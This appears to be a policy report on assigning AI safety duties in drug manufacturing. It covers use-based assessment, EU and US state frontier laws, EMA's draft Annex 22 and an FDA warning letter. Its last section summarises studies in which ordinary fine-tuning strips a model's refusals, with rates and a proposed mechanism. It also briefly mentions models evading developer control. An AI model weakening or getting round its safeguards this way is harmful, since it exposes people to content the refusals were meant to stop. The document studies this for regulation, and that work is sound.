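The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about an AI model without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful attachment or web page. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harmful content is in the attachment or on the page, which the model has no access to. A developer could therefore prevent its model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

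Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about disinformation. Somebody could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards, so even a model that never produced a false statement would have helped them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the scanners that check incoming email. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They concede that responsibility would be easier to assign if safety were a property of models, because developers could then be liable whenever their safety guarantees failed.

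Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports the use-based approach less directly than its title suggests, because it is mainly about deliberate misuse and the laboratory is more worried about honest mistakes. They think the argument also applies to accidents, though less strongly. They make an exception for harm from relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice, where they say studying the models makes sense. A false statement in a laboratory report is closer to that kind of harm than to phishing. If a model often misreads tables of results, it will do so for many deployers, and the developer is in a good position to find out.

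Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting of use. He considers blanket statements in either direction unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept part of this, since they want developers to train models to refuse requests for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. The two sides still disagree about how much harm a developer can prevent without knowing how the model will be used.

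Traditional safety engineering offers a better precedent for the laboratory. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers assess a self-driving car for a particular road layout, speed limit and range of weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. It uses "upstream" for the concerns of people who study the most advanced models, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The use-based approach is downstream, and it works best for hazards that depend on the setting.

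### Changing the purpose under EU law

The EU's AI Act also bases some duties on use. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties, as Mills explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). The same happens if it sells a high-risk system under its own name or substantially modifies one. The company becomes the provider of the system, whereas under the Commission's one-third rule a modifier becomes the provider of a model.

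The Act lists many of the high-risk uses, including screening job applicants. Suppose a drug company buys a general writing assistant and its personnel department starts using it to rank applicants. The company has not trained anything, so it has not modified the model under the one-third rule, but it could still become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. Looking up a listed use is easier than predicting the consequences of every function, but the list will not distinguish as finely between different ways of doing the same task.

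Companies have some time to prepare, because the postponement of the high-risk rules covers the part of the Act that contains Article 25, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. The rules will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the one for ranking applicants. They will apply from August 2028 to systems built into products or serving as their safety components, according to the law firm VdA.

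### A model with no single intended use

Critics can object that a general-purpose model has no single intended use, since people use the same model to write code, translate letters and discuss their symptoms. The FDA's method starts from the intended use, so if nobody can state that use, the manufacturer cannot complete the later steps.

The FDA's spreadsheet example offers a good reply. A spreadsheet is also a general-purpose product, and its supplier does not know that someone will use it to monitor a curing process. The manufacturer that uses it can still validate it, because it knows what it uses each function for. In the same way, the laboratory's system for drafting reports has an intended use even though the base model does not. The deployer chooses that use, which is also a reason for it to do the assurance work that depends on the use.

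This reply works well for a narrow system and less well for an open chat window. A spreadsheet formula that calculates an average does only that, but a language model uses the same weights for every task, and a chemist can change the task by typing a different question. If the drafting system also answers when someone asks whether to release a batch, it has in practice a second use that nobody has assessed.

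According to Innolitics, the FDA notes that a conversation can begin with general information and drift into telling the user what to do, so it would assess realistic conversations with many turns. Adding a line such as "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive. The FDA also suggests testing whether a device stays within its intended scope when users try to push it outside, and would count excessive refusals as a failure.

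Deployers would therefore have to enforce the intended use as well as write it down. The laboratory could give the model no tool for releasing batches, filter out questions about release, and review a sample of its chemists' questions. If the sample showed that they regularly relied on the model to interpret results, the laboratory would have to assess that as a new use or stop it. A company that gives all its staff an unrestricted assistant could forbid critical uses and check that people obey. But it could not assess every possible question, so it could not honestly claim to have validated the assistant for whatever staff might do with it.

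A deployer cannot work out what counts as good enough from a well-defined use alone. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) criticises the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining how a company should set the requirements from which it derives its pass marks when a system's outputs vary. Lenz, an expert on device regulation, thinks the FDA should arguably have dealt with this before discussing risk and methods of assessment. The laboratory might know that a wrong cause in a report would be serious and still not know how many wrong causes in a thousand drafts it could accept.

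The reply also does little to help developers, who have to decide whether to release a model before any deployer has chosen a task for it. Developers can test for the uses they expect, but some hazards are not specific to any use, and a deployer's assessment based on its intended use would not cover them.

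## The case for placing most duties on the model developer

The laboratory uses its model to draft reports on failed tests, but the same model may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent. The laboratory would not test for this, because nerve agents have nothing to do with the model's intended use. If a hazard is present whatever customers use the model for, it makes sense for the developer to assess it once for all of them.

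### Hazards that come with the model

California defined such hazards quite precisely in SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a collection of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

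- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not depend on what a customer bought the model for. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on use is persuasive for phishing emails, but weaker for detailed instructions for a weapon, which have few innocent uses. A tester can find out whether a model will provide these instructions without knowing who its customers are.

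The developer is also much better placed to test the model. It can examine the model before and after safety training, and it can afford to hire people who understand weapons and cyberattacks. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call developers a sensible starting point for regulation because they generally have the resources to reduce risks effectively. Companies further down the chain may have only partial knowledge of the model and limited access to it. There may also be too few qualified people for every company to produce its own safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough in a given setting. An outside evaluator could do some of this work, but would need the developer's cooperation.

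### Why GAMP has no equivalent

A company that follows GAMP starts from its own process and asks what would happen to patients, products or records if the software failed. A faulty laboratory program sold to a hundred companies could spoil results at all of them. But selling the program does not endanger people who have no connection with those companies or their medicines.

GAMP also deals with software that malfunctions, and a model that gives a poisoner correct instructions has not malfunctioned. A supplier assessment would not reveal the problem either, because buyers use it to decide whether a product is reliable enough for their own purposes. A drug company could therefore follow GAMP fully without checking whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

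### How modifying a model can raise the risk

Even if the developer had all the duties, somebody else could undo its work. Williams and colleagues, who write mainly about the EU and the UK, study this problem, focusing on anyone who modifies another party's model, whether by fine-tuning or by other means such as scaffolding (software that structures a model's reasoning or lets it act as an agent). They exclude companies that use a model as supplied. The laboratory would fall within their definition once it fine-tuned its model or taught it to use tools.

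A modifier can raise risk by weakening the developer's safeguards, deliberately or by accident, or by making the model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research that expressed the gain from each improvement technique as the extra training compute needed to match it. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and many more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Someone could improve a model for a good reason, such as finding security flaws in their own software, and still make it more useful to attackers.

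There is less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues admit that verified cases are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace an injury to a particular modification. They point to deepfakes, some of which plausibly came from modified image models. Their case for regulation therefore depends mostly on experiments and the expectation that models will become more capable.

### Three policy options

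Governments could regulate modifiers directly, for instance by making them register, update the model's documentation, test the modified version, restore lost safeguards and report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. But there are a great many modifiers. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the cost, and some might be unable to assess the risks anyway. A regulator could exempt most of them with a threshold based on staff numbers or compute, but these are poor measures of danger.

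Alternatively, governments could make the developer reduce the risks of later modifications. The developer would test what modifiers could do with its model, vet customers, monitor fine-tuning through its API and withdraw access from anyone who broke the rules. It could also build a "buffer" into its safety case, a margin for likely improvements by others. Many developers already do some of this, and the regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise. However, the regulator might have no power over the modifier itself. A developer could exploit this by setting up a subsidiary to fine-tune on data the parent company was not allowed to use.

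The lightest option is to add no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people who carelessly cause harm can be liable. Courts can deal with risks that no rule covers. But they act only after someone has been hurt, and the injured person may struggle to prove what a developer or modifier did wrong. Guidance is quicker to produce and lets governments try out requirements before making them binding, although small modifiers may ignore it.

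Williams and colleagues recommend combining these options. They say governments should issue guidance for both developers and modifiers now, and that any regulation of developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models and be ready to regulate some modifiers directly. A modifier could have duties only if the original model was already regulated. The modifier would also need to have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or to have had other reasons to believe that the risk might now be unacceptable. Such reasons could include a warning from the developer, a marked improvement at tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce the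 risk.

This order is sensible, but it leaves a gap for accidents. If the laboratory unknowingly weakened its model's safeguards, it might have no reason for concern unless the developer had warned it that this kind of fine-tuning was risky. Without that warning, the proposal would not cover the laboratory. The developer's duty to investigate modifications and tell customers about them therefore matters even for modifiers who mean no harm.

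### Generic drugs and modified aircraft

In an appendix, Williams and colleagues also draw on the drug industry, but on its rules for medicines instead of software. A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show the regulator that the drug is equivalent to the original. In the US, it has to show that the active ingredient, dosage form and strength are the same. Drug makers also need permission for major changes to an approved medicine, but in the EU and UK they only have to notify the regulator of minor ones. By analogy, anyone who modifies a model might have to show that their version meets the same safety benchmarks as the original, with a full review only for major changes.

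Aviation has a similar system. An aircraft design needs a type certificate before commercial use. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to an existing design needs a supplemental certificate, and must test both the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft. If the redesign is extensive enough, regulators may treat the result as a new aircraft.

These comparisons support checking the complete modified system, but they do little to support placing most duties on the original developer. The generic manufacturer and the company with the new wingtips do the testing themselves. Both can also compare their work with a product a regulator has already approved, whereas the EU and the American states with AI safety laws do not require such approval for foundation models.

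The appendix's examples from chemicals and food are closer to the developer's position, because in both the supplier has duties based on what a buyer might do later. In the EU, suppliers of certain chemicals that people could use to make explosives must check that buyers have a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions. In the US, makers of food additives must tell food producers how to use the additives safely.

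### What the law requires of developers

The EU's AI Act and three American state laws now give developers duties of this kind. According to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, SB 53 was unusual in targeting developers when other bills had targeted deployers.

Under the EU AI Act, a model poses "systemic risk" if its advanced capabilities could significantly affect areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights, with effects that can spread along the value chain. The Act requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Releasing the model as open source does not exempt the provider from its duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

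The state laws apply to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and, when it releases a model, publish a report that includes the model's intended uses. "Large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The developer chooses most of the framework's content, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous. The table compares the laws, and its entries for the states draw on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

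| Law | Models covered | Main duties of the largest developers | Position of a company that only modifies a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate and test the model; reduce risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | Normally becomes a provider only above the Commission's compute threshold |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a framework and risk assessments; report incidents within 15 days | No separate rule; the definitions leave some doubt |
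| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as California; report incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | Same definitions as California |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as New York, plus an annual independent audit | Similar definitions, with slightly different wording |

In November 2026, New York opened registration and its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

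The Illinois audit is the closest the laws come to a drug company's supplier assessment. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In Illinois, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer and must see the unredacted documents. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Customers will in effect share one audit, as drug companies sometimes do. But the auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law, so the laboratory will not learn from the audit whether the model is good at drafting reports.

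### Whether the state laws cover modifiers

To decide whether a model is a frontier model, California counts the compute from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. According to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, this seems to mean that a company fine-tuning an open-weight model must count the compute someone else used to train it. Airbnb uses the Qwen model extensively, so it might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service. If the law did not count the earlier compute, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer fine-tuned models near the frontier with little oversight. Curl would count all the compute but apply the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business.

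*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, takes the opposite view, that a company that customises someone else's model has no duties, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used". This seems the better reading. A fine-tuned model can be a frontier model because of its total compute without making the fine-tuner a frontier developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* might be less clear, because a version from before the governor signed it omits "the person has used".

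The laboratory is safe on either reading, because training its 8-billion-parameter model took less than 1% of 10²⁶ operations. A large drug company that fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model would have more reason to worry, because it could easily exceed the $500 million revenue threshold. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on updating the definitions by 1 January 2027.

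Legislators have considered clearer rules for people who modify models. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered some models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final version adopted California's definition instead.

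### Unforeseen uses, excessive restrictions and open weights

Developers can test whether a general-purpose model could assist with weapons or cyberattacks without knowing each customer's plans. They can fine-tune the model and give it tools, as a determined attacker might, and see what it can then do. Developers cannot foresee every use or modification, and this is a much stronger objection to making them test for ordinary errors. A developer has no reason to test whether its model will mistake a diluted sample for a contaminated one, but the laboratory using it does. The argument for developer duties therefore covers a small number of very serious hazards, and the deployer still does most of the work of checking a particular system.

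A developer that is liable for what others do may also become too restrictive. It could forbid fine-tuning altogether, or keep long records of customers' conversations to prove that it had monitored them. Drug companies have particular reason to worry. A developer might block fine-tuning on data about chemical or biological weapons, but Williams and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to separate such data from general biological data, so a company with ordinary toxicology reports could be refused. If the developer checked its customers, as suppliers of explosive ingredients do, it could give known drug companies more freedom, but monitoring would still conflict with the confidentiality of unpublished research.

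Open weights are the hardest case, because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy. *More on SB 53* warned that California might hold the original developer responsible for updating its report after a stranger modified the model. The law as passed probably does not go that far, since the duty arises when a developer itself makes a modified version available. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer can also argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

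The developer can still assess the model before releasing the weights, assuming that somebody will remove the safeguards. Williams and colleagues suggest that if the model could not cause unacceptable harm without them, modifiers who alter its safeguards could be exempt from further duties. If it could cause such harm, licensing or registration would not stop an anonymous modifier who ignored the rules, so the developer would have to prevent the harm by withholding the weights.

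## The case for keeping generative models out of critical decisions

In July 2025, European medicines inspectors proposed barring drug companies from using large language models for anything that directly affects patients, products or records, however much assurance work had been done. Companies could still use the models for minor tasks if a qualified person took responsibility for the results. By contrast, scaling assurance work to the extent of change, scaling it to the model's use and assigning it to the developer all assume that enough work by the right party will make a generative model fit for a critical use.

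### What the draft covers

The proposal is *Annex 22*, a six-page draft on artificial intelligence in drug manufacturing. An inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S. Neary (2026), of the Irish regulator, writes in *General Regulatory Update* that the group had been revising Annex 11, the EU's guidance on computerised systems, and decided that AI needed a separate annex. Annex 22 would apply well beyond Europe, because companies that export medicines to the EU must meet EU manufacturing standards wherever they operate.

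The draft covers only models that are static, meaning that they do not learn from new data during use, and deterministic, meaning that identical inputs produce identical outputs. A network with frozen weights that accepts or rejects vials from photographs would normally qualify. A company could use it in a critical application after testing it against criteria set in advance and putting it under change control.

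The drafters say that companies should not use models without these two properties in critical applications. They then exclude generative AI and large language models by name, using the words "Following the above" to present the exclusion as a consequence of that rule. In non-critical work, qualified and trained staff must always be responsible for checking that a generative model's outputs suit the intended use.

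For models within its scope, the draft lets a company do less testing if a person makes the final decision and the company monitors that person's performance. This option does not apply to language models in critical work, so a company could not make such a use acceptable by adding a human reviewer.

The laboratory that uses a model to draft reports on failed tests would have to decide whether that use is critical. The restriction would probably not cover editing a chemist's prose, but it would cover helping to decide whether to release a batch, as under the FDA's draft guidance on credibility. A model that copies results from the database into the report is harder to classify, because a copying error would damage the record's integrity even if a chemist later noticed it.

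### The regulators' reasons

The drafters do not explain the exclusion, but some of them have described their approach elsewhere. Ib Alstrup, a Danish medicines inspector, is the drafting group's rapporteur. In slides on inspecting AI, Alstrup (2021) advised inspectors to concentrate on the test and the test data rather than on how a company designed and trained the model. One example was an activity tracker that used a static algorithm to measure patients' sleep and scratching at night, with no person checking its output. *Questions to critical GxP AI/ML applications* (Alstrup, 2021), a set of draft questions for inspectors, likewise covered only static models that had learned from labelled examples.

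If the test is the main evidence, the model in use has to be the one the company tested. Alstrup defined a static system as one trained to a specific level of performance and then used unchanged. A model that keeps learning will drift away from the version that passed. A model whose answers vary at random could pass a test case once and fail it the next time. On this view, moving work from the deployer to the developer does not help, because neither can produce evidence that remains valid.

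The regulators also worry about errors that are hard to notice. In its later questions to experts, EMA asked about hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact) and about uses where staff are unlikely to detect a fault that could seriously affect a patient. A chemist can often see that an instrument has failed, but an invented test result in a well-written report is harder to catch because it looks like any other result.

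Alstrup has also seen a company trust its supplier too readily. According to an ISPE article, inspectors at a major pharmaceutical company found that a critical system was completely unvalidated and that the company had accepted its cloud vendor's assurances. In the same article, Alstrup said that regulators should create guardrails and let companies choose the technology. The draft is hard to reconcile with that principle because it rules out one technology by name.

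### Where the variation comes from

A language model can give different answers to the same input even when its weights are frozen. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose that, when naming the cause of a failed test, the model gives "contamination" a probability of 70% and "dilution" 30%. Two runs on the same data would then name different causes 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The deployer can remove this variation by setting the software to always pick the most probable token, if the supplier allows it.

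Arithmetic is a smaller source of variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds the numbers for any one request. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

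Engineers can write the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this usually makes it slower. A laboratory that runs open weights on its own machines could do this and also keep the weights, software and hardware fixed, but one that uses an API depends on the supplier to do so.

A company that took all these steps would have a language model that is static and deterministic by the draft's definitions, but the draft would still exclude it because it is a language model. The draft should allow this model unless the exclusion rests on some other property, which the draft does not name.

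Determinism is also of limited use, because it guarantees the same output only for identical inputs, and a laboratory hardly ever investigates exactly the same failure twice. A deterministic model could name a different cause for the same results if somebody reworded a sentence in the description.

A model can also be consistently wrong. Bhandari advised a company whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations (departures from approved procedures). The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it rated every deviation at a packaging site as low or medium because it did not find the words it had learned, such as "sterile". Some of those deviations should have been rated high, and making the tool more repeatable would not have corrected them.

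A better reason to treat most language models differently from a vial inspector is that their tasks are more open-ended. The vial inspector receives one kind of image and gives one of two answers, so the company can describe its inputs and count its errors. A language model that writes a report can omit a result, invent one or draw the wrong conclusion, and no list of possible errors will be complete. By this reasoning, a language model that could only answer "accept" or "reject" might qualify for critical decisions, but one that wrote free text would not, even if it wrote the same text every time.

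### Variable assays and human operators

The drug industry already relies on processes that vary. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026), a consultant who advises drug makers on AI, gives the example of a cell-based potency assay, which measures a medicine's strength by its effect on living cells. Two runs on the same sample will differ, so companies establish how much variation to expect, set limits, check that the assay is working properly and have qualified staff perform it. People vary even more, and Drapeau notes that companies respond by training staff, giving them procedures and monitoring their work, without expecting the same answer from them every day.

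This is a good reply to an objection based on randomness alone, but it is weaker against errors that repetition does not reveal. An analyst can repeat an assay, average the results and run a reference sample of known strength alongside. Asking a model the same question ten times shows how much its answers depend on chance, but if the model misreads a particular kind of table, all ten answers may contain the same error.

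Drapeau accepts that randomness is only part of the problem. The company may be unable to inspect the training data or reconstruct why the model gave an answer. The model's apparent confidence may have little to do with whether it is right, and the supplier may change the model. Human analysts pose some of the same problems, since nobody can inspect everything an analyst has read. But analysts trained in different places tend to make different mistakes, whereas sites that use the same model may all make the same ones.

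### The consultation and the workshop

The consultation closed in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). ECA Academy's *AI and Hallucinations in the GMP Environment* reports that many companies and associations asked for permission to use generative AI. At a February 2026 meeting, industry associations asked regulators to allow language models in critical manufacturing uses if a robust risk-based framework supported them. The regulators said they were listening and had no position yet.

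ISPE (2025) argued in most detail that the drafters should allow generative and even continuously learning models in critical uses when a company has evaluated them rigorously and can justify them by risk. It also objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical. International guidance on quality risk management treats risk as a matter of degree, and a related guide sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. ISPE pointed out that the drafters never define "direct impact", so cautious companies might treat almost everything as critical.

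ISPE is right about the definition, as the laboratory's difficulty classifying its own system suggests. ISPE's proposed performance measures for generative models are less convincing because they include coherence, or logical consistency, and a report can be coherent but give the wrong cause.

Regulators have taken the comments seriously. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters had to decide whether to stop asking if a model is deterministic or probabilistic and instead consider its impact on product quality and patient safety, and how a company could reduce the risks. This change would bring the annex close to the use-based approach that ISPE and the FDA already favour.

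EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, says the drafters wanted advice on "guardrails", meaning controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. The table summarises the main questions and gives the presenters' associations, as listed in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026).

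| Topic | Presenter from | What EMA asked |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory pathways | EFPIA, the European drug makers' federation | How could the annex accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and how should companies validate adaptive ones? |
| Technical reliability | PDA, an association for drug manufacturing science | Can guardrails reliably stop hallucinations and fabricated data, and what should happen when they fail? |
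| Human oversight | EFPIA | How much human review is still necessary with guardrails in place, and is it enough? |
| Validation over time | ISPE | What evidence would justify relying on guardrails, and how can they stay effective when the model changes? |
| Limits of the approach | EFPIA | Are there critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient? |
| Security and outsourcing | PDA | What are the risks when somebody else controls the guardrails, and how can companies still audit suppliers? |

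EMA's question about limits matters most to the case for exclusion. A regulator could let language models summarise records for a critical investigation and still forbid them to release a batch. EMA also asked whether guardrails might sometimes take so much effort that a company would do better not to use the model. Setting limits, or concluding that guardrails take too much effort, would keep generative models out of some decisions without banning the whole technology.

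The agenda lists five presenters for the six topics. All are from industry associations, most of which want the rules relaxed. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, and asked presenters to explain where experts disagreed, so the drafters may have heard a wider range of views than the agenda suggests. But much of the evidence for a change came from the companies that would benefit from it.

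The exclusion is still a proposal. EMA first expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but by June it expected publication in early 2027, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026). Drapeau reports that the working group planned to send its text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Bhandari still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November. EMA says it expects a report from the workshop, which should give a better idea of whether the final annex will keep the exclusion.

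### Qualifying the person and the system together

Whatever the final text says, Drapeau thinks companies should qualify a specific combination of person, system, version and use, and stop trying to validate a language model by itself. For example, a laboratory would have to show that a particular chemist, using a particular version of the drafting system for a particular kind of report, produces work that meets criteria set beforehand. Finishing a course would not be enough to make the chemist "AI qualified". If the person, system, version or use changed, the laboratory would have to reassess the combination.

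He takes the idea from the way companies test sterile production. In an aseptic process simulation, staff run the filling line with a nutrient liquid in place of the medicine and carry out every step of real production. If microbes grow in the filled containers, the simulation has failed. The company tests the operators, equipment and room together because strength in one cannot make up for a fault in another.

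The use has to be narrow for this to work. Drapeau contrasts a system that finds and summarises earlier deviations for a human investigator with one that decides the probable root cause. Both could use the same model and the same records, but success at the first task is not evidence of ability at the second. The laboratory would have to separate summarising the data from explaining the failure, because "reports on failed tests" would be too broad a use to qualify.

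The company could then test reviewers by planting specific faults in a draft, such as an invented reference, an unsupported claim about a cause or an altered fact, and checking whether they find them under normal time pressure. Drapeau admits that people tend to trust automated output and may miss errors that leave no visible trace. The test also measures only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake the company thought of, whereas microbes will grow in a nutrient liquid wherever they came from.

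Joint qualification could also take a lot of work. If the laboratory had 12 chemists, used its system for three tasks and received four significant model updates a year, it could face 144 reassessments a year (12 × 3 × 4). It could reduce that number by keeping each version for longer or by having fewer people review the drafts. The laboratory, as the deployer, would do most of this work. The developer would mainly need to offer stable versions and give notice of changes. Without that notice, the laboratory would not know when its evidence no longer applied.

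The proposal addresses part of the case for excluding generative models. It gives a company something definite to test even when the model's output varies, and it keeps a named person responsible for the decision. It would not justify letting a model make a critical decision alone, because the evidence would come from the person and the model working together.

### The FDA's warning letter

In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter of 2 April to a Michigan maker of homeopathic medicines, the FDA objected to what it called inappropriate use of artificial intelligence. Purolea had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production or control records without the required review. The FDA told the company that anyone who uses AI to help create such documents must review them for accuracy and compliance, and that failing to do so breaks the rule on the duties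 of a company's quality unit.

The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold its products without first validating the process for making them. The company replied that it had not known about this requirement because its AI agent's output never included it. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for manufacturing compliance, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation.

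The FDA's warning letter to Purolea is poor evidence about how a competent company would fare with AI. Inspectors found insects and filth in the factory, and Purolea had released products without testing them for microbes, so it would have failed the inspection anyway. The letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). A lawyer interviewed by Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, did not think the letter meant that the agency opposed AI.

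The FDA's position, however, differs from the European draft. Specifications and master production records determine what goes into every batch and how staff make it, so an error in them could directly affect product quality. European inspectors would probably treat writing them as a critical use and keep language models out of it. The FDA allows a company to use AI for these documents if its quality unit reviews and approves the results. That review depends on people who know the rules independently of the model. Purolea could have checked every sentence its AI wrote and still not learned that it had to validate its process.

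## Whether a developer's safety evidence survives fine-tuning

If a chemist writes a faulty macro in a spectrometer's program, the program still collects spectra as it did when the supplier tested it. The GAMP tiers depend on this separation, because they let the buyer rely on the supplier's evidence for everything outside the custom part. Fine-tuning lacks this separation because it changes weights that the model uses for every task, and even a small set of added weights can affect any answer. Only experiments can show how much of the developer's evidence still applies afterwards, and researchers have run many since 2023.

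### Ordinary fine-tuning and refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that already refused most harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Each model made a single pass through popular public datasets of harmless instructions and answers. One of these, Dolly, had 14,624 examples after the researchers removed questions about safety. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst score.

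| Model | Training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards more on some topics than others. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through most often, so a short test on a few topics could have missed the damage. People can also remove safeguards deliberately with little training, but in this case the damage was unintentional.

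Both models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models, mostly small Llama and Mistral ones. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly made both the Llama and Mistral models fulfil substantially more unsafe requests. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model might fulfil 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. A deployer's earlier test therefore does not fully cover a model retrained with a different seed, even if the data and other settings are the same.

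In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on only 100 harmless examples. Models that had answered almost no harmful requests before fine-tuning answered up to 85.7% of them afterwards. Guo and colleagues had done the models' safety training themselves, so commercial models with more extensive safety training may be less affected.

The researchers' explanation is that a model learns about harmful subjects in its first stage of training, and safety training mostly connects its recognition of those subjects to a refusal. To see how fragile the connection is, they measured how sensitive the model's answers were to small changes in its weights. A single direction of change accounted for about 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, against 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning, sensitivity in part of the last layer rose 11.2 times for refusals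 and only 1.2 times for science questions.

They also measured the model's leaning towards refusal or compliance at each layer. The refusal signal still grew through the layers of the fine-tuned model, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger. Refusals were easy to restore, as would be expected if the model had kept its recognition of harm. A few safety examples brought them back, and starting the model's answer with a refusal-style phrase cut the rate of harmful answers by 50%.

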